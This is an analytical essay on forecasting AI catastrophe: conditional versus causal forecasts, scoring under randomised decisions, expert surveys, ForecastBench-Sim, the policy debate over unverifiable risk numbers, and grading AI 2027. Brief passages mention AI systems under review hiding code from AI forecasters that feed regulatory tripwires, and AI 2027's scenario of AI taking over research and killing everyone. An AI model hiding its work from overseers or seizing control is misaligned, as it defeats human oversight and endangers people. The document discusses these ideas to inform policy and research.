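Suppose an organiser asks forecasters for the probability of a catastrophe if governments adopt a policy, and again if they don't. One of those conditions won't be met, so nobody will see what would have happened under it. The organiser therefore voids the forecast for that condition and leaves it out of the score. A prediction market refunds the bets, and Alexander thinks this nuisance is partly why such markets have been slow to try conditional questions.

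If the organiser voids the first question when governments don't adopt the policy, the forecaster's best answer is 6.5%, the risk of catastrophe under the policy. Governments adopt it in 38% of the worlds above, so she has a 38% chance of being scored, and her answer doesn't affect that chance. Counting a failed condition as "no catastrophe" would be simpler, but it would change her best answer to 0.38 × 6.5%, or 2.5%, which is the chance that governments adopt the policy and a catastrophe happens.

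Telling forecasters to answer the causal question doesn't change what the score rewards, so the forecaster should still expect 6.5% to score best. If she instead reports 3.35% with the policy and 6.7% without it, she should expect her Brier score to be worse by 0.001 where governments adopt the policy and by 0.0015 where they don't. These penalties are small, but she would receive them for giving the minister the right answer.

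### Choosing at random

Voiding bets on the options not chosen works only if the forecast doesn't affect which option people choose. In a decision market, the forecast affects the choice by design. Traders bet on the outcome of each option, the decision-maker picks the option with the best price, and the market refunds bets on the others. Suppose prices imply a 3% risk under option A and 5% under option B, and one trader has good evidence that B's risk is only 1%. If she bets that B's risk is lower and the decision-maker still picks A, she gets her money back. Unless she can move the price far enough to change the decision, she has no financial reason to share what she knows.

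A forecaster who can change the decision may have a reason to lie, like the one in the previous section who exaggerated the risk of doing nothing.

Random choice can fix both problems. Suppose the government picks the option that the forecasts favor 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. The organiser divides each score by the chance that the government would pick that option. The forecaster's expected score is then

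chance of A × (score on A / chance of A) + chance of B × (score on B / chance of B) = score on A + score on B

The chances cancel, so she gains nothing by changing them. In the earlier example, her expected total is now 0.11 if she is honest (0.09 for the forecast without the policy and 0.02 for the one with it) and a worse 0.12 if she exaggerates.

The same division corrects the misleading forecasts in the first example. Suppose governments decided by lottery, with an 80% chance of adopting the policy in dangerous worlds and a 20% chance in benign ones. Dividing the number of worlds with the policy by the chance of adoption turns 240 dangerous worlds into 300 and 140 benign worlds into 700. This restores the true mix of worlds and gives a risk of 3.35% with the policy.

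But the lottery has to be real, so the decision-maker must sometimes take the option that looks worse. Doing this less often makes the scores noisier. If the government picks that option only 1% of the time, the organiser multiplies the scores of forecasts about it by 100. A forecaster who gave a catastrophe a 2% chance under that option would get a Brier score of 96 instead of 0.96 if the catastrophe happened.

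Few governments would let a lottery decide whether to license powerful AI systems, especially if forecasts suggested that one option was much safer. Even if they agreed, there would be only one world to observe. Trying different policies in different countries wouldn't give independent results. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey of 272 experts described below, notes that the world might still be at risk if one country regulates dangerous AI and others don't.

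Forecasts can be hard to score when regulators act on them. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes giving AI forecasters access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. They would estimate the chance of specific disasters within one to twelve months if a company deployed its system, and regulators would act on those estimates. If regulators blocked every system with an estimate above 1%, however, those estimates could not be checked because the systems would never be deployed. A forecaster could then give 5% to every system and never be shown wrong. Scoring those estimates would require releasing some of the blocked systems at random.

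Randomising smaller decisions is much easier. A regulator with ten inspectors and 40 companies could draw lots to decide which companies to inspect first, and forecasters could predict how many serious incidents those companies and the rest would each have that year. In the laboratory trial described earlier, Hong and colleagues similarly chose at random who could use language models, so the forecasts of both groups' results were causal forecasts that people could check.

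### Two safeguards against an outbreak

Most forecasts about AI interventions don't have that advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it under 13 scenarios about what language models could do, and again for some of those scenarios with safeguards in place.

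| Scenario | Experts' median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do certain dangerous laboratory work | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their leading models' weights private and make the models harder to trick into giving dangerous help. The other was for major economies to require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Based on the median forecasts, the two together would remove about 90% of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The 0.4% forecast is for both safeguards combined, so it doesn't show which one a government should choose if it can pass only one.

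The first two rows again raise the problem of distinguishing conditional forecasts from causal ones. A high test score is evidence that AI has other skills that might help someone cause an epidemic, but the score itself can't cause one. The increase to 1.5% therefore reflects what experts would infer from the score, and training a model to do worse on that test wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer. The safeguards are closer to real interventions, and the experts probably imagined adding them to an otherwise unchanged world. But if the experts expected governments to require screening only after a frightening incident, their 0.4% also includes whatever danger led to the incident.

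One of the conditions came true almost at once. Most participants had expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so by April 2025. The experts' answers implied that the risk for 2028 should then be about 1.5%. Yet in the institute's later survey about the laboratory trial, the median forecast for a similar and slightly broader event in 2028 was 0.3%. The two panels consisted of different people, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that people asked to imagine a test result may react to it more strongly than people making forecasts after it has happened.

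The estimates for the safeguards are almost impossible to check. At most one combination of capabilities and safeguards will exist in 2028, so all the other forecasts will be void. Even if AI by then has the skills in the third row, a year without such an epidemic would favor 0.4% over 1.25% by a factor of less than 1.01. Researchers could find out much sooner whether people can get past the safeguards, for example by paying some to try, but they wouldn't learn how many people want to cause an epidemic or what else would stop them.

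### Comparing two scenarios for 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who gave lower probabilities of catastrophe for all 24 kinds of AI risk when they assumed pragmatic mitigations instead of business as usual. According to MIT FutureTech, the questions began with phrases like "Assuming Business as Usual", and the experts answered by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

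"Assuming" could make a forecast either conditional or causal. A strictly conditional forecast might be lower under business as usual than with mitigations, because five years without any added safeguards may mean that AI turned out to be harmless. The experts' forecasts were higher under business as usual for every risk, so they probably imagined adding the mitigations to the same world, which makes their forecasts causal.

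All 24 reductions were statistically significant. This means only that experts consistently gave lower numbers, as one would expect, for a scenario that Saeri and colleagues had defined as an effort to reduce the risks.

The differences between the reductions look more useful. Among the four risks in the previous section, the average fell by 58% for competition between developers or states, 44% for dangerous capabilities, 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 39% for concentration of power. On concentration of power, one expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures alone won't easily reverse that advantage.

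The largest reductions in percentage points were mostly for risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations: these risks may be easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or a high number may have more room to fall. They can't distinguish between these explanations using their survey. They also didn't ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost, and they suggest a separate expert study on that.

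Adding up the reductions for each category would also be a mistake because, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the categories overlap. A single AI cyberattack that cost $100 billion could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition, so preventing it would lower three estimates at once.

In 2030, people will be able to see whether any disaster passed the survey's threshold for a catastrophe, but it will be much harder to say which estimate to score. Governments and companies will almost certainly have added some safeguards by then, so the "business as usual" condition won't have been met. But nobody specified how much they would need to do to meet the "pragmatic mitigations" condition. An organiser applying the usual rules for conditional questions might therefore have to void both sets of forecasts.

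### Laws that follow accidents

Some earlier forecasts were about specific laws. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, held a two-day workshop with about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the median forecasts as authoritative.

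One question was about AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Participants thought there was a 90% chance that agents would learn to improve their own supporting software if governments did nothing, and a 67% chance if governments restricted the software connections that let agents call language models. Adding export controls on powerful models lowered the estimate to 60%. But participants gave the restrictions only a 7% chance of becoming law by 2027. If the restrictions would cause the drop from 90% to 67%, a campaign that raised their chance of becoming law from 7% to 17% would make self-improvement about 2.3 percentage points less likely.

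Another answer from the workshop gives good reason to doubt that such differences are causal. Participants gave a 30% chance that the US would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if it didn't. A moderate catastrophe was any disaster that led a senior official from one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to express concern publicly. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of one was 40%. Out of 100 worlds, 12 would then have a catastrophe followed by limits, and 6 would have limits without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would have happened in 67% of the worlds with limits but only 34% of those without, even though the limits hadn't caused any of the catastrophes. The participants expected governments to behave like those in the first example.

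Many of the workshop's deadlines have passed, so some of its simpler forecasts can now be checked. For example, participants gave a 15% chance that the US would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reports in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The forecast looks too low, though that depends on whether a rule that lasted 15 months counts.

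This doesn't help us assess the effects of the laws. If the restrictions on agents aren't in place in time, the 67% forecast will be void. The 90% forecast can still be scored, provided someone can decide what counts as an agent improving itself.

### AIRO's policy scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute has started asking AI models similar questions. The paper introducing its AIRO dashboard includes preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios. On its project page, the institute presents conditional forecasts as a way to study how AI capabilities and policies affect catastrophic risk. AI models could also answer the long lists of background questions that a causal forecast requires, since they don't get tired.

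The catastrophe forecasts will be as hard to check as any others, but AIRO offers a quick test of their consistency. Each model has forecast how its estimate of the risk by 2030 would change if AI progressed faster than expected by March 2027. If that happens, the institute can compare the predicted change with the actual change in the model's estimate. It could do the same for a policy scenario if a government adopted a similar policy. Other news will also affect the new estimates. Newer models may have replaced some of the old ones by then, so the institute would need to keep running the old models for a fair comparison.

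A model could pass this test and still be wrong about the risk both times. But if its estimates rarely changed as it had predicted, there would be little reason to trust its predictions of how a policy would affect the risk.

### Playing the same world twice

Researchers can score causal forecasts directly if they can run the same world more than once. In 2017 the research agency IARPA proposed using games of *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires, for this. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) did it for AI forecasters with Freeciv, a free version of the game. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen later. Researchers can then copy the saved game, change one thing, and let both copies continue.

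They separate three kinds of forecast, where *Y* is an outcome and *X* is an event:

Unconditional: P(*Y*)

Conditional: P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of *Y* in games where *X* happens by itself

Causal: P(*Y* | do(*X*)), the chance of *Y* if the researchers make *X* happen

In a pilot, Lee and colleagues turned one civilization into a republic or gave it 500 gold. Nine AI models forecast the results. On average, each model's updated forecasts were closer to the outcomes than its original ones would have been, though some were still poor. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one, but 0.360 when the civilization became a republic, which is worse than always answering 50%.

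In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models in a larger study, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*. They replayed each starting position 1,000 times, which let them compare a forecast with the event's approximate true probability instead of a single outcome. For the conditional questions in Freeciv, they told each model one true fact about what happened after turn 60 and asked for a new forecast. When the fact mattered, models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by too much or too little. On average, they would have done about as well by ignoring the fact.

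Most of the models' error probably came from poor starting forecasts rather than from the size of the changes. Their average squared error was 0.119, while someone who knew the true probability before learning the fact, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015. The models were given only a written report, while the replays used the complete saved game, but even a simple average from other games scored 0.064, better than any of the models.

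The causal questions in this study used a simulated epidemic instead of the strategy game. Models read a report on an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people and predicted how many more would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of them got a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did best. When predicting the outbreak without a vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same report.

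Telling a conditional question from a causal one is much harder than knowing that a vaccine reduces infections. In Freeciv, a civilization that becomes a republic on its own may already be ahead in science, while one that researchers convert may be losing. A model that can distinguish these cases should give different forecasts for them. Neither study has tested this with the same event in both forms. Alexander reports that the institute plans to use Freeciv to test how well AI distinguishes the three kinds of forecast, and he expects a better measure of conditional skill within a few months.

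He thinks the results could be informative even though the real world is harder to predict, because the gaps between the three kinds of forecast might be similar. There is some evidence that mistakes in the game carry over to the real world. In long-range Freeciv forecasts, 56% of the true numbers were above the level that models gave a 25% chance of being exceeded. When models forecast historical measles cases in the US 20 weeks ahead, 82% were above that level.

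Skill may carry over less well to real events. Among the 17 models that took both tests, those that did better on the vaccine questions tended to do better on ForecastBench, which uses real events, but the correlation was only 0.45 and could easily be due to chance. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules. They don't pass laws in response to alarming forecasts or look for ways around laws that cost them money, so a model could predict them very well and still misjudge how AI companies would respond to a new regulation.

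## Should probabilities that cannot be checked guide policy?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can tell which forecasts of catastrophe were right. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that governments should leave these forecasts out of the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind researchers making such forecasts or companies using them, but they object to a government restricting people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify.

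Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a policymaker who acts on a forecast has to give reasons for it, unlike a tipster giving odds on the Kentucky Derby, and has to get those reasons from the forecaster. They consider three ways a forecaster could supply them and conclude that none works for extinction from AI.

### No past cases, no theory, no track record

Most risk estimates come from counting similar cases, as when a car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as the similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

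A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory. In one Sherlock Holmes story, a thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Holmes works this out and calculates that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching the thief on the next stakeout. Forecasters can similarly use physics to derive the probability of an asteroid impact. People who try this for AI often assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that is right, it only helps to predict when such AI will arrive, not whether people could control it.

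That leaves personal judgement. In the XPT, the middle half of estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12% among AI experts and from almost zero to 1% among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer. A good record on elections doesn't reassure them, because elections are so different from extinction and a habit of overstating rare risks would hardly affect a forecaster's scores.

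Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would reveal a similar bias among election forecasters, but there is no comparable test for forecasts of extinction. They admit that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set that possibility aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to justify restrictions.

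The last step is the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government cites a 3% risk of extinction to ban open models, which anyone can download and run. It would owe the people who lose those models an explanation of why the risk is 3% rather than 0.03%, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it couldn't give one.

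### What they recommend instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor policies that would help even if the existential risk from AI were negligible, and they see a role for forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call their approach resilience. It includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reports of harmful incidents, and help for people who defend computer systems. They oppose policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open models, because they think these are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few companies whose safeguards might fail.

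The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that restrictions based on harms that haven't happened yet are sometimes warranted, but need stronger reasons. The reasons must be stronger still if the restrictions burden companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if a government bypasses the normal process of making law. The paper describes US export controls on chips as a modest intervention.

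### What a number adds

Some critics reject any probability for an event that can happen only once. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues against them that space agencies would act differently if the chance of reaching Mars by 2050 were 5% rather than 25%, though "unlikely" describes both. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him, but they argue that nobody has good grounds for choosing between such numbers for AI risk.

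Alexander also points out that 50% is the right probability of heads both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. This is true for a bet on a single toss, but a minister should want to know which kind of coin her 50% describes, because she could learn a lot about the biased coin from a few test tosses.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus at the time, argues that numbers show where people disagree. In her example, one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand, while the second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

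In fact, the first person's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least

1% × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

This is ten times the original estimate, so either one in a million was too low or the reaction to the attack was too strong. The mistake supports Hickman's argument, because nobody would have noticed it if the person had said "very unlikely". But this check only tests consistency. The second person's forecasts are consistent, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still ask where the 10% came from.

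Hickman also argues that numbers make people accountable. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. The forecast did well, but it could be checked within weeks. People who estimate the risk from AI can be held to account only on nearer-term questions, and the XPT found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and estimates of the risk.

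### Doing nothing is also a decision

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that refusing to give a number still involves a judgement about the risk. Doing nothing is one of the options, so he thinks decision-makers have to work with rough estimates. He also reverses Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof. He thinks the people who want to dismiss a risk of extinction need the stronger case, because wrongly dismissing a real risk would be far worse than worrying about a false one.

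Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large trials to draw on, but ignoring their estimate meant relying on a worse one.

I think Price is right that inaction needs a justification too. A citizen who believes the risk is 10% could reasonably reject a policy that exposes her family to it, just as a software company could reject a ban on open models. But his low bar is for taking a risk seriously, and a government can do that by paying for research and warning systems. Meeting that bar doesn't justify a particular restriction, which might not work. One worry is that almost everything would be forbidden because of tiny probabilities of harm. Price answers that the estimates for AI are far from tiny, but this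 relies on the estimates in dispute.

Another essay, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, sets the bar at a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. That figure falls between the XPT's medians of 0.38% and 3%, but those are probabilities of extinction itself. Someone who gives extinction only a 0.4% chance could easily give the development of such technology a much higher one.

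Uncertainty is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they too have no past cases or tested theory from which to derive that probability. Their reasons, such as the danger of relying on a few companies, are judgements like the forecasters' own. In their 2025 Knight Institute essay, they also recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models, while admitting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who gave such an AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years would probably not recommend this. Their advice therefore depends on an unstated estimate of the risk.

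### Why the estimates vary so much

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous writer titotal mentions a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. People guessing the population of Tanzania can't be wrong by that much, because they know it is larger than a village's and smaller than China's, but they have no such limits when guessing the probability of a rare event.

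Even a large dataset may not make an estimate reliable. Researchers fitted a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. titotal extended the curve to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. But the largest death toll in the data is only about a thousand times the smallest, while extinction would require a toll ten million times larger still. If the curve bent slightly downwards, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

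Other errors come from how people reason. Some people feel it would be arrogant to give a probability below 5% on a subject they know little about. For a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, 5% would be about 700 times the scientific estimate of around 1 in 14,000.

Breaking a forecast into steps can make the estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, but a candidate who survived the early stages was more likely to survive the later ones.

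In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), titotal adds the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high. Suppose ten risks are all really 0.1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The highest estimate will almost certainly be 1%, so a government that funds work on the risk with the highest estimate will overestimate that risk tenfold.

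titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. These are good reasons to distrust any particular estimate, but they don't show that the risk is small. Suppose an observer thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Her median is 0.1%, but her average is 2.2%, and the average is what matters when she compares costs and benefits. Most of it comes from the one in five chance she gives to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask how she justifies that one in five, but anyone who ignores the 10% is giving it a weight of zero, which is even harder to justify.

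### When the disagreement matters

A government doesn't need to know the exact risk to decide on a policy. It only needs to know whether the risk is high enough to make the policy worth its cost. Suppose the probability of extinction is *p*, extinction would do harm *H*, and a policy that costs *C* would remove a fraction *r* of the risk. The policy pays if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*)

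Suppose that licences for the most capable AI systems would cost the world $10 trillion in lost benefits and cut the risk by a tenth. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, and value each life at $1 million, extinction would do $8,000 trillion of harm. The licences then pay if the risk is above

10 / (0.1 × 8,000) = 1.25%

The superforecasters' median of about 0.4% is below this threshold. The AI experts' 3% is above it, and so is 10%, which Narayanan and Kapoor say would be high enough to make AI a top priority. Whether the licences are worth having therefore depends on which estimate one accepts. The table uses invented numbers to compare the licences with two other policies.

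| Policy | Cost | Cut in risk | Pays above | At 0.4% | At 3% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $0.1 trillion | 2% | 0.06% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licences | $10 trillion | 10% | 1.25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long halt to AI development | $200 trillion | 50% | 5% | No | No | Yes |

All three estimates justify the research, so the disagreement between them doesn't matter for that decision. But someone who puts the risk at 0.01% would reject the research, so even a cheap policy depends on some minimum estimate unless it has other benefits. Screening orders of synthetic DNA, which Narayanan and Kapoor support, could prevent enough attacks unrelated to AI to justify its cost even if AI posed no risk.

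A minister who can't choose between estimates of 0.4% and 3% can still decide on the licences. They are worthwhile if she gives the 3% estimate at least a one in three chance of being right. She can't prove that judgement, but if she rejects the licences because the risk is uncertain, she is implicitly giving the 3% estimate a lower chance.

The other numbers matter just as much. If the licences removed only 2% of the risk, the threshold would rise to 6.25%, and the experts' 3% would no longer justify them. If each life were instead valued at $10 million, the threshold would fall to about 0.13%, and all three estimates would justify the licences. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that limiting access to AI makes a catastrophe more likely, the licences are a bad idea at any probability, and a higher risk makes them worse. People arguing about licences should therefore settle whether the licences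 would work before they argue about whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%.

Values can also decide the answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. It finds that a realistically cautious planner would spend a lot to reduce the risk, and might give up AI that can do all human work if the risk couldn't be removed completely. These conclusions change only if greater wealth can make people better off without limit, which a forecaster can't settle.

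### Forecasts as regulatory triggers

Some industries already have numerical limits on risk. US aviation guidance, for example, says that failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) would like AI companies to set such limits too, but think risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle decisions alone. For now, they want companies to rely mainly on limits on what their models can do, which is easier to test. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "tripwires" of this kind, capabilities that would require strong and possibly costly safeguards.

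Abaluck worries that a test may reveal a dangerous capability too late. He proposes using a forecast from AI systems with inside access to the companies as the tripwire. If the forecast probability of disaster got too high, regulators would pause development of the leading models and could send in human auditors. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck does not set a threshold, but he says a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly require action.

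He wants each forecast to be as precise as a prediction market contract. In his example, forecasters assume that OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without better biological safeguards. They then estimate the chance that an incident to which the model substantially contributed will kill at least a million people by June 2029. Because such events are rare, he would first test the forecasters on more common outcomes, such as release dates, unreleased models' benchmark scores and minor security incidents. They would have to show that inside access makes them more accurate than superforecasters and prediction markets.

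This record would need to include many unlikely events, because skill at predicting release dates is little evidence of skill at judging a 1% risk. Suppose the forecasters give a 1% chance to each of 500 independent security incidents. If they are right, about 5 should happen, but if the true chance is 3%, about 15 should. A regulator could fail the forecasters if ten or more happened. That rule would fail accurate forecasters about 3% of the time and pass forecasters who understated the risk threefold about 7% of the time. The regulator would also have to store every forecast before the outcome was known, and use questions that could still be scored if AI development were paused. Even a good record on minor incidents would not show that the forecasters could judge how likely one was to escalate and kill a million people.

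Companies could try to manipulate the forecasts by keeping risky work out of the records the forecasters see. Abaluck proposes audits and criminal penalties for this. Companies could also write research notes designed to reassure the forecasters, which would be harder if the companies didn't know which models were reading the notes. The AI systems under review might also hide code, and Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent that.

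The rules could create loopholes too. If the limit is 1% per release, a company could split a risky release into five smaller ones with a 0.9% risk each, for a total risk of 4.4%. Abaluck suggests the headline figure might be the highest of several risks. If so, a system with three independent risks of 0.9% would pass even though its total risk was 2.7%.

The regulator's choice of forecasters could also decide the result. AI models can disagree as widely as AIRO's four did, so a regulator who wanted to impose or avoid a pause could pick models whose estimates supported that choice. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving more outside assessors and asking different ones about different steps towards a disaster, which would make it harder for any one assessor to sway the overall estimate.

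Abaluck's proposal partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because the forecasters would have short deadlines and a record that people could check. It does less to meet their demand for a public explanation, because the forecasters would release only probabilities and keep their reasons in sealed records for regulators, to protect trade secrets. A company's customers might lose access to a model because of a probability without being able to see the reasons for it.

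A trigger with milder consequences would be easier to justify. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could require a company to notify its regulator or test its model more thoroughly. Suppose an extra audit costs $50 million and removes only a thousandth of the risk of extinction. By the formula above, the audit's benefit exceeds its cost if that risk is more than about 0.0006%, so forecasts too rough to justify a pause could still justify an audit.

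## What does fair criticism of a forecaster require?

If forecasts are going to influence policy, people have to be able to criticise them, but critics make mistakes too. They misquote forecasts, grade only some of them, or confuse bad luck with bad judgement. Much of the argument about AI forecasts has centred on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors knew of no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through.

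### Grading a story

The AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own story, *AI 2027*, in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of real events against the pace of the story. If something takes six months in the story and a year in reality, reality is moving at 50% of the story's pace.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
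| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, while computing power grew mostly on schedule. Averaged across categories, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The story covers the 33 months from its publication to the end of 2027, so at that pace its events would take about 51 months and end in mid-2029.

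The result depends on the averaging method. Taken individually, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84%, the story would end in mid-2028, a year earlier. The project preferred 65% because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less important than what AI can do. That reason is sensible, and the project also published the more flattering numbers, so readers can disagree.

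In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, but it had also changed the list of predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where AI had fallen well behind, and some predictions about computing power, where it mostly hadn't, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from faster progress. Regrading the old list as well would have shown this.

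The project also admitted to wrong predictions that matter more than their weight in an average score suggests. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the project saw no sign of this. The project's largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in a survey of the public.

These grades are easier to interpret next to another forecast. The best SWE-bench score was 72% when the authors made their prediction, so a forecast of no progress would have been 2.5 percentage points too low, while the story's forecast was 10.5 points too high. The story's revenue forecast was only 10% too low. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey was almost 50% too low on a similar question, though that survey closed over two months before the story came out. The project also reports that most of the story's descriptive predictions were on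 pace, but admits that one of them, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true at publication.

Admirers of a forecast can also grade it carelessly. In autumn 2025, one admirer said that the story's predictions for August had come true about a month late. Part of the evidence was a score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark named in the prediction. One model had scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one. When a reader pointed out the difference, the admirer corrected the post but argued that the versions were close enough, because another model had scored lower on the new version. That may be true, but readers can't judge it unless the grader quotes the original prediction.

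### The most likely year

The AI 2027 authors considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but thought a later date was more likely than not. Many people mistake this for a prediction that it would arrive in 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, and spreads the other 49% over later years, with no more than 9% in any one year. Her most likely year, or mode, is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she gives an 82% chance that it won't arrive in 2027.

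The story's first big milestone, reached in March 2027, is a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. If we take the middle of each year and assume a constant pace, Kokotajlo's median implies about 60% of the story's pace and Lifland's implies 37%. A pace of 65% is therefore behind the story but slightly ahead of Kokotajlo's forecast and far ahead of Lifland's. It doesn't show that they expected too much, too soon, because neither had March 2027 as his median date.

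The press made this mistake when AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that the *Guardian* and other outlets compared the old mode with a new median, and presented results from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work had in fact moved from 2028 to December 2030. The year in the title *AI 2027* probably added to the confusion, and the project accepts some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians prominently.

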